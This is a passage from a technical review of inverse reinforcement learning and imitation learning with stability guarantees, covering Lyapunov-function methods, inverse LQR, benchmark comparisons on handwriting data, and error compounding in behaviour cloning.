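The positive function λ(x) sets how strongly the person acts in each state. With several actions, B² becomes a sum over the actions, weighted by a matrix R of effort penalties that the observer has to supply. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how to get a policy from a CLF without such a formula, by solving a small optimisation problem in each state, but a formula is easier to fit to data.

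The candidates for V are polynomials, which remove the need for a grid. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but checking that it is a sum of squares is much easier, and a sum of squares can't be negative. For example,

2x² + 2xy + y² = x² + (x + y)²

To run the check, a computer looks for a matrix H with no negative eigenvalues such that the polynomial equals mᵀHm, where m is a list of simpler terms such as x, y and xy. This is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The check is slightly too strict, because it rejects some polynomials that are never negative but aren't sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

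Tesfazgi and colleagues require both V − μ and −dV/dt − μ to be sums of squares, where μ is a small polynomial that is positive away from the target, such as 0.001 times the squared distance. They also assume that f and g are polynomials, because dV/dt has to be a polynomial.

#### Why the direct problem isn't convex

The coefficients of V appear once in A but are squared in B². As an example, Tesfazgi and colleagues take dx/dt = x + u, V = cx² and λ = 1/2. Then

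dV/dt = 2c(1 − c)x²

which is negative if c > 1 or c < 0. These two ranges are separate, so the constraint on dV/dt is not convex. But V also has to be positive, which excludes c < 0 and leaves a convex range.

The difficulty is real with two state variables, though. Take

dx/dt = y + u and dy/dt = v

with actions u and v, equal effort costs and λ = 0.05. Both 40x² + 5.5y² and x² + 2xy + 4y² fall along every trajectory of their own policies. Their average is 20.5x² + xy + 4.75y². At x = 1 and y = 5, its policy gives u = −2.3 and v = −2.425, and the average rises at a rate of about 6.6. Two admissible candidates can therefore have an inadmissible average.

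#### The two-step procedure

To get around this, the algorithm fits V and λ separately. It first fixes λ, for example at 1/2 everywhere, and replaces the requirement that V falls with the requirement that V is not flat anywhere except at the target. If the actions can move the system down V's slope, choosing a large enough λ later will make V fall.

Even the ban on flat places isn't convex, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition. In every state, the directions in which V and a reference function rise fastest must form an acute angle. This condition is linear in the coefficients of V. If the reference function is x² + y², V must increase along every straight line away from the target. The algorithm then uses this V as the next reference function, which allows V's shape to bend further. In the tests on human handwriting, it did this for five rounds and kept the V with the best score.

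With V fixed, the algorithm fits λ while requiring V to decrease over time. This problem is convex because dV/dt is linear in λ.

In the reaching example, suppose noise in a few recordings makes u = −0.9x the best-fitting policy, under which the hand would drift away from the cup. The algorithm first sets λ = 1/2 and finds V = 0.9x². This V doesn't fall along the policy's trajectories, but it is flat only at the cup. The algorithm then keeps V fixed, which makes the policy u = −1.8λx, so λ has to rise from 0.5 to just over 0.556 to ensure that the hand reaches the cup. The predicted movement is very slow, though, because the constraint corrects the fitted policy only as far as stability requires.

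If both programs have a solution, the learned policy brings the state to the target from every starting state. This guarantee is stronger than the 2021 one, which covers only a bounded region and brings the state only to a ball. But the 2024 theorem covers motion without noise, whereas the 2021 constraint accounts for the average effect of noise.

The theorem also promises that a suitable λ exists, and this part needs more than the paper assumes. Its proof treats B² as positive wherever V has a slope, which is true only if the actions can push the state in every direction. A person moving an arm controls its acceleration, not its position directly. With position x and velocity y,

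dx/dt = y and dy/dt = u

and V = x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy + 2yu. When the arm is momentarily at rest, y = 0 and V stays constant whatever the person does, so no λ can help. The program for λ may also fail because it allows only polynomials of a fixed degree. The observer finds out when this happens, however, since the solver reports that there is no solution. If the solver does return a λ, the proof of stability is valid for any number of actions.

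### The objective behind the learned policy

Tesfazgi and colleagues also worked out which objective a policy of this form optimises. Suppose the demonstrator minimises the integral of l(x) + ½u². Given any CLF V, let

λ = (A + √(A² + 2B²l))/B²

Their theorem shows that u = −λB is optimal for the meaningful cost

(½λB² − A) + u²/(2λ)

We can check this by substituting the cost into the HJB equation. The bracket becomes ½λB² + u²/(2λ) + Bu, which has its minimum of zero at u = −λB.

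This cost is closely related to the original one. The formula for λ is the positive solution of ½λ²B² − λA − l = 0, so ½λB² − A equals l/λ. The modified cost is therefore

(l(x) + ½u²)/λ(x)

The paper gives this result for the case in which V and the demonstrator's value function V* have the same level sets, though possibly with different values on them. The algebra works for any CLF, but if the level sets match, λ is the ratio of the slopes of V* and V, so u = −λB is also the demonstrator's own policy.

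Suppose a person reaching for a cup minimises 1.5x² + ½u², which gives k = 3 and V* = 1.5x². Let the learned function be V = x² + x⁴. In one dimension, both functions have the same level sets, and

λ = 3/(2 + 4x²)

The learned policy is exactly u = −3x. But V is the value function for

(1.5x² + ½u²)(2 + 4x²)/3

An observer who mistook V for the person's own value function would conclude that distance and effort both matter three times as much one unit away from the cup as they do close to it, and could not detect the mistake from the movement.

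The formula for λ contains the state cost l, which the observer doesn't know, so the algorithm fits λ to the data instead. The theorem then no longer ensures that the policy is optimal for a meaningful cost. Stability only requires λB² to be greater than A, but the theorem's cost is positive only if ½λB² is greater than A. For example, V = x² and λ = 0.75 give the hand k = 1.5. The policy is stable because λB² − A = x², but the cost is not positive because ½λB² − A = −0.5x². An observer could add the stronger condition to the program for λ and the program would remain convex, but with this V it could no longer represent a person with k = 1.5.

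V can also differ from V* for other reasons, even if the predicted movement fits the recordings. In states that the person never visited, the prior and the constraints determine V. If the observer chooses the wrong R, for example by treating turning the shoulder and turning the elbow as equal effort when the shoulder takes more, V will be distorted to compensate. And if the actions can't push the state in every direction, even someone who knew the policy completely could work out the slope of V only in the directions the actions can push.

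### Linear systems: one convex program

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the optimal policy has a closed formula, and the observer doesn't need a substitute for it. Write the dynamics as xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + Guₜ, the policy as u = −Kx and the cost as xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, estimate K and the closed-loop matrix M = F − GK from recorded states and actions by least squares. They choose R and look for matrices P and Q that satisfy

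P = Q + KᵀRK + MᵀPM

(R + GᵀPG)K = GᵀPF

where P has only positive eigenvalues and Q has no negative ones. Since K and M are already known, both equations are linear in P and Q, and the search is a single convex program.

One program can cover both optimality and stability because both use the first equation. That equation makes the value function xᵀPx decrease at each step by that step's cost, so xᵀPx is also a Lyapunov function when the cost is meaningful. Nguyen and Dao prove that if the estimates are exact, any solution gives a Q whose optimal policy is stable and equal to the demonstrator's.

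For the doubling system with R = 1 and no discounting, someone who shrinks the distance to 40% at each step has K = 1.6, and the equations give P = 4 and Q = 0.8. Someone who shrinks it to 60% has K = 1.4, which would require Q to be about −0.47, so the program has no solution even though the behaviour is stable. A solution exists only for people who at least halve the distance at each step.

Errors in the estimates can also leave the program without a solution, so Nguyen and Dao propose a version that minimises the violation of the two equations instead of requiring them to hold exactly. The observer can then compute the optimal policy for the resulting Q, which may be stable even if the estimated K isn't.

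#### When the policy is still unknown

With few recordings, it can be better to fit K and the cost together. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, search among the K that are optimal for some Q and R for the one that best fits the recorded actions. The equations now contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. It becomes convex if either K or the group P, Q and R is fixed, so the algorithm alternates between solving for K and solving for P, Q and R. It may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

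Requiring optimality biases the result if the demonstrator is stable but not optimal, like the person who shrinks the distance to 60%. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, therefore require only stability. The set of stable policies isn't convex in K, but the stability condition can be rewritten to be convex in P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹, where P is the matrix of a Lyapunov function. This rewriting excludes no stable policy. The fitting error isn't convex in these variables, so again the algorithm may not find the best fit.

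#### When the machine differs from the demonstrator's system

A demonstrator may have used a newer or less worn machine than the one that has to copy the behaviour. Nguyen and Dao model the difference as an unknown change in how the state evolves without any action and in how strongly actions affect it. They estimate the second machine's dynamics from its own data and compute the policy that would make it move like the first.

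That policy is stable, but it may not be optimal for any Q and R. To fix this, Nguyen and Dao add a term 2xᵀNᵀu to the cost, so that the price of an action can depend on the state in which the person takes it. They show that every stable linear policy is then optimal for some cost. For the person who shrinks the distance to 60%, one such cost is

0.335x² + 0.925xu + u²

which is positive unless x and u are both zero. The program for P and N is convex as well. If the difference between the machines varies at random, they look for the Q and N that work best on average, which takes repeated small adjustments instead of a single convex program.

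If a class of costs can explain every stable policy, learning a cost from that class reveals less about the person. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) shows that each stabilising linear policy is optimal for infinitely many quadratic costs of this kind. These costs differ by more than scale, so choosing one requires information beyond the policy.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures how well the data determine the cost. For tasks that end at a fixed time, it uses a convex program to estimate Q and R from estimated policies, fixing the scale by setting the sum of R's diagonal entries. It then finds the change in Q and R that affects the equations least and computes the size of that effect. If the effect is close to zero, a small error in the estimated policy can produce a large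 error in the cost. This is a failure of inferential stability even if the behaviour is stable.

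## How well do these methods predict, and what exactly is guaranteed?

Tesfazgi and colleagues tested their CLF method on simulated agents with known value functions and on people, whose objectives are unknown. The learned policies reached their targets, as the proofs guarantee, but how closely they followed the demonstrators' paths varied a great deal. The tests on people compared the policies only with the movements used to train them.

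### Recovering a known value function

The first test of the 2021 version used a linear system with two state variables and quadratic costs. The observer saw one noiseless step from each of 120 states in a square 10 units wide, and enforced the stability constraint on an 11 × 11 grid. In the parts of the square that contained data, the level curves of the learned function had the same shape as those of the true value function. Elsewhere, the learned function was no longer quadratic, because a sum of bumps has no fixed form that would determine its shape where data are missing. Tesfazgi and colleagues judged the match from a contour plot and did not report a numerical error.

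For the 2024 version, they wanted a nonlinear problem with a known answer, so they worked backwards. They chose the value function

V*(x, y) = 0.1x² + 0.5y² + xy² + x⁴ + y⁴

and solved the HJB equation for the dynamics that go with it. Without any action, a state on the x axis settles at the target if it starts within about 0.74 of it and runs away if it starts further out. The candidates for V were polynomials of degree 8, so the search had many more coefficients to fit than the true function needed.

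The observer first saw 49 single steps from the lower left quarter of the region, then 98 from the left half, and finally a grid of steps from the whole region. With 49 steps, the inferred level curves matched the true ones only in that quarter. The area where they matched grew as the data covered more of the region, and with data from the whole region only small deviations remained.

The demonstrator never visited the other three quarters. With 49 steps, the learned policy still brought every state there to the target, but V had the wrong shape. Each action points down the slope of V, so the policy also pushed in the wrong directions. Even though this simulated demonstrator met all the assumptions almost perfectly, the guarantee ensured only that the policy would reach the target, not that it would take the right route.

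### Learning from people

In the 2021 test with human data, the demonstrator moved to a target in a two-dimensional space while avoiding high-penalty areas. A policy learned from four trajectories of 11 samples each reached the target in simulation, and a plot of its movements showed the same preferences as the demonstrations. Again, there was no numerical measure of error.

The proof behind this result is weaker than the plot suggests. The constraint grid had 10 × 10 points on a square 6 units wide, so if it ran to the edges, no state was more than about 0.47 from a grid point. V may therefore rise anywhere within 0.47 of the target. The program also estimated the average change in V from only five random draws, so the check is approximate.

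The largest test used the LASA handwriting set, a common benchmark for learning from demonstrations. It contains 30 letters and other shapes, which people drew seven times each. Each drawing had 1,000 samples, so the observer had 7,000 per shape. Tesfazgi and colleagues scaled the drawings to a square 2 units wide and compared the 2024 version of their method with two others.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which alternates between training a classifier and a policy. The classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce actions that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. The inferred reward is part of the classifier. AIRL needs no formula for the dynamics because the policy learns by acting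 in the environment, but nothing in the procedure makes the policy stable.

*Learning control Lyapunov function to ensure stability of dynamical system-based robot reaching* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2014) presents CLF-DM, which learns a stable motion plan but not an objective. CLF-DM first learns a Lyapunov function from the demonstrations, then uses any regression technique to fit an equation of motion, which need not be stable. During the motion, it corrects the equation's output so that the Lyapunov function decreases. The resulting plan gives a velocity for every position, and the robot still needs a controller to follow it.

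The averages over all 30 shapes were as follows, with lower scores being better:

| Measure | CLF method | AIRL | CLF-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (× 10³) | 67 ± 33 | 8 ± 5 | 13 ± 12 |
| Dynamic time warping | 124 ± 66 | 333 ± 34 | 70 ± 32 |
| Piecewise curve mapping | 86 ± 36 | 334 ± 42 | 55 ± 31 |

### What the measures reward

Squared error is low only when the predicted position is close to the demonstrated one at each moment. The square roots of the three average squared errors are 0.26 for the CLF method, 0.09 for AIRL and 0.11 for CLF-DM, on drawings up to 2 units wide.

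Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures how closely two curves follow the same path, regardless of timing. It matches samples on one curve with samples on the other and adds up the distances between them. One sample may match several on the other curve, but the matching never goes backwards. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, give the rule for finding the match with the smallest total. The smallest total up to any pair of samples is the distance between those two samples plus the smallest of the totals for three earlier pairs, reached by going back one sample on the first curve, on the second, or on both.

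Suppose a hand is at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 cm at five successive moments, and the prediction is 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm. The mean squared error is 0.6 cm², but the DTW distance is zero, because the prediction passes through the same positions in the same order. Piecewise curve mapping also compares the geometry of the curves.

In the earlier example of a person with k = 1.5, the observer's model moved the hand along the right line to the cup but much too fast. With closely spaced samples, the DTW distance would be tiny despite this error.

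The stability proof is about whether the pen ends at the target, which none of the three measures scores separately. Tesfazgi and colleagues show whether it does for four of the shapes. AIRL's policy diverged on the C-shape and settled at a wrong point on the Z-shape and the trapezoid. The other two methods reached the target on all four.

AIRL's two scores are hard to reconcile. DTW can match the samples one to one, so its total can't exceed the sum of the distances at equal times. For 1,000 samples and a squared error of 0.008, that sum is at most 89, or 126 if the error is an average over the two coordinates. The reported DTW is 333, so the two measures can't both have compared the same pairs of 1,000-sample curves. Perhaps the simulated movements continued after the demonstrations ended, and only DTW counted the extra time. AIRL's DTW score would then depend on how long the simulation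 kept running with the pen in the wrong place.

### What the guarantee cost in accuracy

The CLF method had about eight times AIRL's squared error. The stability requirement can't explain most of that gap, because CLF-DM is also stable and its error was only 13. The CLF method places more demands on its Lyapunov function, because the same polynomial has to prove stability and set the direction of every action. The algorithm also replaces the exact stability condition with a stricter one during part of the search. When the demonstrations were highly dynamic, the learned policy sometimes skipped part of the shape and took a cautious route to the target.

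The comparison doesn't test the same method with and without the constraint, so it doesn't show how the guarantee affects accuracy. Evidence from other methods is mixed. Pathak and colleagues note that strict stability constraints often made an early method for learning motion plans less accurate. In *Let the Dynamics Flow*, Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026) found that their stable motion model matched or beat the best existing methods when the demonstrations contained one typical way of moving. It did much better than them when there were several, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

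The four illustrated shapes make the CLF method look better than it was overall. On those four, its average DTW was 36, slightly better than CLF-DM's 39, and it had the better score on three. Over all 30 shapes, its average was 124, compared with 70 for CLF-DM.

CLF-DM scores better than the CLF method on all three measures, but Tesfazgi and colleagues print its scores in grey because a robot can't execute a motion plan directly. They had a standard tracking controller follow the plan for the Z-shape with two settings, one of which made it react a hundred times more strongly to position errors than the other. The resulting movement depended heavily on the setting. This is a good reason to discount the scores if a machine has to draw the shape. But the scores are still relevant to predicting how a person's pen will move, because the plan is already a forecast and doesn't need a controller.

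### Limits of the handwriting test

Each method was trained on all seven drawings of a shape and then scored on the same seven. The table therefore shows how well each method fitted the drawings it was trained on, not how well it would predict an eighth drawing or one from a new starting point.

The people who made the drawings weren't steering an unstable system, either. LASA comes without dynamics, so Tesfazgi and colleagues added an unstable cubic system for each shape and treated the drawing as the work of someone acting on it. This gives the CLF method and AIRL a policy to learn, but it also affects which objective they infer. Suppose a hand moves as dx/dt = −2x, and the observer assumes the dynamics dx/dt = ax + u. The policy must then be u = −(a + 2)x, and the cost qx² + u² that explains it has

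q = 4 − a²

From the same recording, an observer who assumes a = 1 infers q = 3, and one who assumes a = 0 infers q = 4. If the observer assumes a = 3, no positive q explains the movement.

AIRL's results depend on random starting values, so Tesfazgi and colleagues trained it five times on each shape and kept the run that tracked the demonstrations best. AIRL's reported tracking error is therefore lower than a typical run's. This selection doesn't necessarily favour runs that end at the target, since a policy can track a demonstration closely and then drift away.

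*Geometric Contact Flows* (2025) also points out that no trajectory in the LASA data set crosses itself, because the set was meant for models in which position alone determines velocity. The models compared here could not reproduce a figure of eight, which passes through its centre at two different velocities.

### What an inferred objective adds to a stable motion plan

Learning an objective may add little when conditions stay the same. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that learns a policy but no usable reward. The two scored about equally on four simulated control tasks where the training and test conditions were the same.

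The objective becomes useful when the dynamics change. The reaching hand with dx/dt = x + u and u = −3x starts 10 cm from the cup and is 1.4 cm from it after a second. If errors start to grow twice as fast, so that dx/dt = 2x + u, a motion plan that stores only dx/dt = −2x still predicts 1.4 cm. An observer who knows the policy, and assumes that the person keeps using it, predicts 3.7 cm. An observer who has inferred the cost 3x² + u² can solve the forward problem again and find that the person should now correct harder, with u = −4.65x, which gives a prediction of 0.7 cm.

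The accuracy of that last number depends on the inferred cost. The cost 135x⁴ + u⁴, which explains the original movement equally well, gives u = −3.62x under the new dynamics and a prediction of 2.0 cm. All of the predicted movements reach the cup, so a guarantee of arrival doesn't help the observer choose between them.

Fu and colleagues tested this use of an objective. In one simulation, they moved a maze wall after training to block the route shown in the demonstrations. Agents that reused a copied policy, or a reward tied to particular actions, kept trying the old route. Only agents using a reward that depended on the state alone consistently reached the goal by the new route.

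In a second simulation, a four-legged robot had learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. An agent trained on AIRL's inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130. The copied GAIL policy scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. The inferred reward therefore transferred to the altered robot, but training on it gave less than half the score of training on the true reward.

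AIRL needs a restriction to make this work. Adding the term

γh(next state) − h(current state)

to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever function h is. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether such a term is present, and if the inferred reward has absorbed it as a reward for particular actions, it can recommend the wrong ones once the dynamics change. AIRL learns h separately and lets the remaining reward depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, the states are linked closely enough by possible moves, and training reaches its optimum. The restriction can hurt imitation. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with it and 1,840 without it.

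The CLF method infers V, which already combines the cost with the dynamics under which the person acted. Tesfazgi and colleagues acknowledge that AIRL's reward generally contains more information than V. Their experiments don't change the dynamics, so they don't test whether V helps predict behaviour after such a change.

They argue that their V captures the demonstrator's intention better because the drawn shapes are clearly visible in its surface, but hard to recognise in AIRL's value functions and CLF-DM's Lyapunov functions. One reason is that AIRL solves the forward problem only roughly during training, so its reward and policy may not match. But the CLF method computes every action from the slope of V, so any V that reproduces a drawing must contain its shape, whatever the demonstrator had in mind.

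### When a machine runs the policy

The stability theorem applies to the learned policy acting on the assumed dynamics. If engineers install that policy on a robot whose dynamics they have measured correctly, the theorem holds for the robot, even if the demonstrator was not optimal or never reached the target.

Real machines differ from their models. With dx/dt = x + u and u = −3x, a constant push of 4 cm per second leaves the hand resting 2 cm from the cup. If errors grow more than three times as fast as the model assumes, the hand moves away from the cup. Pathak and colleagues describe a similar gap in proofs about motion plans, which assume a "perfect executor" that tracks the plan exactly. They add two controllers that correct for disturbances, and prove that the robot then stays within a certain distance of the planned path. In simulations on LASA shapes with a sudden disturbance, the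 controllers reduced the DTW distance from the plan to 12% of its uncorrected value.

Timing can also break the guarantee. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues point out that a system that is stable in continuous time may not be stable when a computer updates it in steps. Suppose a computer applies u = −3x to the hand but holds each action for h seconds before measuring again. Over one such interval, the distance from the cup is multiplied by

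3 − 2eʰ

The hand converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires h to be below about 0.69 seconds. At 0.8 seconds, the hand overshoots the cup each time and ends up 45% further away than it was before.

### When the policy predicts a person

The constraint makes the model converge, so the theorem guarantees that the model's hand will reach the cup. The guarantee applies to the person's hand only to the extent that the person behaves like the model, because the person doesn't run the learned policy and the constraint can't change what they do.

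Suppose someone's true policy is u = −0.9x, which is too weak to bring the hand to the cup. A hand that starts 10 cm away is 27 cm away after ten seconds. As with the noisy recordings earlier, the constraint makes the inferred correction slightly stronger than u = −x, so the method predicts that the hand will still be almost 10 cm away after ten seconds but will eventually arrive. More recordings of the same person wouldn't fix this error, because the true policy isn't among the candidates.

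The same happens if the person has another target. A hand movement that stops 2 cm short of the cup, at a spoon the person wants to pick up, can be stable. But V has its only minimum where the observer placed the target, so the model has to predict that the hand will move on to the cup.

Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that requiring the model to converge excludes no successful agent. They already assume a single target where random errors vanish, so any agent that completes the task must converge to it. They add that human movement is naturally regular.

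The argument is sound if the observer already knows that the person will succeed. In a factory where a trained worker puts the same part in the same place all day, this may be reasonable to assume. In rehabilitation, one of the uses Tesfazgi and colleagues have in mind, a robot may need to predict whether a patient's arm will reach the cup at all, which it can't do with a model that assumes success.

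Successful demonstrations also don't establish stability, which requires convergence to the target from every state in the region, including states in which nobody has observed the writer. Seven drawings that end at the target show only that the writer reached it from seven starting points within the recorded time. The method also assumes a stationary policy, meaning one that stays the same over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Schultheis, 2025) lists this among the common assumptions that often don't match how people behave.

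An observer can check how much of a forecast comes from the constraint by fitting the same model without it. If the unconstrained model also converges, the prediction that the hand will reach the target doesn't depend on the constraint. If it doesn't, either errors in the data have distorted the fit or the person wasn't going to reach the target, and the constrained model predicts arrival in both cases.

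## What goes wrong when a stable expert is copied without a stability constraint?

*Behaviour cloning* is the most direct way to copy a demonstrator, whom the imitation literature calls the *expert*. It fits a policy to the recorded states and actions by ordinary regression, without inferring an objective or checking where the actions lead. A cloned policy can match the recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail badly when it runs.

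Suppose a person always carries a cup across a table along the same line, and the copy steers slightly to the left. The hand is now in a state the person never showed, so the copy's next action is partly a guess. A bad guess takes the hand further from the line, where the demonstrations give the copy even less information. This *compounding error* affects both a robot that runs the copy and an observer who predicts a long movement by running the copy in a simulation.

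Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*. Two distances, x and y, each double at every step unless corrected, and the expert brings both to zero in one step. Each of m demonstrations starts with x = 0 and y = 1 with probability 1/m, and otherwise with x = 1 and y = 0. If m is large, there is a 37% chance that no demonstration starts with y = 1. A policy that corrects x and ignores y then fits the data perfectly. But when y starts at 1, it keeps doubling, so the policy's expected total error over T steps is at least 4(2ᵀ − 1)/m. For 1,000 demonstrations and 20 steps, this lower bound is about 4,200, although no recorded action was larger than 2.

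Errors compound less when there are only finitely many actions, such as moves in chess. Proofs going back to Ross and Bagnell (2010) show that the error then grows at most like a power of the number of steps. These proofs assume that the copy chooses exactly the expert's action most of the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that this assumption fails for continuous actions. Regression on n examples can come within about 1/n of the expert's action, but it almost never matches it exactly.

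The difficulty remains when actions are rounded to a finite set, because rounding errors can compound too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that these errors grow only polynomially if the dynamics are stable and the policy nearly always picks the same rounded action in neighbouring states.

### Incremental stability

The doubling example has unstable dynamics, so it is no surprise that errors grow. To find out whether they also grow when everything is stable, Simchowitz and colleagues use a stricter property than behavioural stability, *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. It compares two runs of the same system, one from x₁ with actions u₁, u₂, … and one from x′₁ with actions u′₁, u′₂, …. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the distance between the two states after t steps is at most

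Cρᵗ|x₁ − x′₁| + C(|uₜ − u′ₜ| + ρ|uₜ₋₁ − u′ₜ₋₁| + … + ρᵗ⁻¹|u₁ − u′₁|)

A change in the starting state or in an action may therefore be magnified at first, but the bound on its effect shrinks by a factor of ρ at every step. The system xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ has this property with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If each action is wrong by at most ε, the state is never off by more than ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2ε, however long the system runs.

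The dynamics can have this property on their own, when the actions are fixed in advance, or in closed loop with the expert, when somebody disturbs the expert's actions. If the copy's own closed loop has it, compounding is not a problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost the copy incurs when it runs, its *execution error*, is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times its *training error*, which is the total error of its actions in the states the expert visits. L limits how fast the copy's actions change from state to state.

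A stable expert doesn't guarantee a stable copy. The expert's closed loop damps an error of a given size, but errors can grow as the copy moves away from the demonstrations. If they grow faster than the loop damps them, the copy diverges.

### The 2025 lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the dynamics are incrementally stable both on their own and under the expert. The dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and involve no randomness. From n demonstrations, it is possible to learn a policy whose training error is at most a constant times εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as a power of n. But for any algorithm that returns a *simple* policy, some task in the family makes the execution error at least a constant times

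the smaller of 1.05ᴴ εₙ and 1/(ML²)

where H is the horizon, the number of steps the copy has to run, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of its policy. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

A policy is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the current state and its randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The expert's policy is simple, and so is a smooth neural network with or without a fixed amount of noise. The bound concerns the worst task in a family built to prove it, so it doesn't imply that ordinary tasks are this bad. But it rules out a general guarantee based only on the stability of the expert and the dynamics.

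### Two systems that look the same

The heart of the proof is a pair of systems that an observer can't distinguish from the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers, system A is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.4xₜ + 0.6yₜ + uₜ and yₜ₊₁ = −0.6xₜ + 0.2yₜ + vₜ

and system B is

xₜ₊₁ = −0.9xₜ + 0.6yₜ + uₜ and yₜ₊₁ = 0.2yₜ + vₜ

with actions u and v. Both settle at zero if left alone. In system A, this happens because a positive x pushes y down, which in turn pulls x back.

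The expert in system A uses u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. The expert in system B uses u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. Each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its size.

Now suppose that every demonstration starts with x = 0. Then x stays at zero, both experts use u = −0.6y and v = 0, and the recordings from the two systems are identical. A copy learns the term −0.6y but nothing about how to respond to x. Close to the target, a smooth policy is nearly linear, so the copy uses roughly u = ax − 0.6y for some number a. The term −0.6y cancels the effect of y on x, so each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B.

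x shrinks in system A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a makes x shrink in both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but x still grows by 15% per step in either system. Using either expert's policy in the other expert's system makes x grow by a factor of 2.3 per step.

Taking no action would have been safe in both systems. The copied action −0.6y causes the failure in system A because it breaks the link through which y limited x. The expert compensates with a correction to x that never appears in the demonstrations.

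Something still has to push x away from zero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert follows an irregular curve to land exactly on the target. The copy learns the curve from only n examples, so it misses the target by about εₙ, and its own feedback then magnifies the miss. The copy could avoid this by not using −0.6y when x = 0, but that would be an error in states the expert does visit. That is where the limit 1/(ML²) comes from. Adding the same noise in every state doesn't help either, because the noise cancels when we compare two runs with the same random draws.

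### Why inferring an objective doesn't help

The bound applies to any simple policy, regardless of how an algorithm arrived at it. This includes a simple policy that an observer finds by inferring a cost and computing the optimal policy for it. The bound applies even if the observer is told the cost that will be used to score the copy.

The observer needs to know the dynamics to solve the forward problem, which turns a cost into a policy. But the demonstrations fit systems A and B equally well, and a policy that is optimal in one can be unstable in the other.

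The bound doesn't cover methods that interact with the environment, such as adversarial IRL. These methods could tell the two systems apart by taking no action for one step from x = 1, since x would move to 1.4 in system A and to −0.9 in system B.

### What happened in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction, with four state variables and 8,192 demonstrations. They ran each cloned policy for up to 32 steps and recorded how far it strayed in the direction where the expert stays at zero. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose. Anyone who chose a version of the policy by its error on held-out demonstrations would have picked a worse one.

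Taking random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but ended up closer to the expert than any learned policy, because the dynamics damped the errors. A *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by refining random noise in steps, did better than ordinary cloning. Its randomness can differ from state to state. It did better still when it generated and executed four or eight actions at a time.

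### Ways to escape the bound

Dropping any one of the conditions that make a policy simple can make the construction fail. In the example, the copy could use a = −1.4 on odd steps and a = 0.9 on even ones. One of these values is right for each system, so x reaches zero within two steps, after growing by a factor of at most 2.3. A policy with memory could instead use x's response to identify the system.

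The copy could also toss a coin at every step to choose between −1.4 and 0.9. The average size of x still grows by 15% per step, but the chance that x has not yet reached zero halves at each step and is below 0.1% after ten, so large errors become rare instead of typical. For a broad class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound on a version of the error that gives more weight to rare failures. This error can still grow exponentially, up to a ceiling that falls more slowly than the training error as demonstrations accumulate.

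These tricks are tailored to this construction, and the evidence for diffusion policies is experimental. Better data is a more general remedy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the execution error of ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon, apart from a term for rare states at the edge of the data. This holds even if the dynamics are unstable, provided the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable. But skilled experts may not supply such data. In the example, both experts remove any error in x at once, so x is zero in every recorded state after the first.

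Unlike a human expert, a computer program can directly supply the missing information about how it would react to small deviations. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) trains the copy on the program's actions and on its feedback gains, which describe those reactions.

### Committing to several actions at once

An *action-chunking* policy observes the state, plans several actions, and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent errors from compounding, so that the execution error is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon.

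Their proof requires dynamics that are incrementally stable on their own. The copy's policy must also be stable under the dynamics model it plans with, even if that model is wrong. Finally, the chunks must be long enough for the dynamics to damp the errors that arise whenever the copy observes the state and replans.

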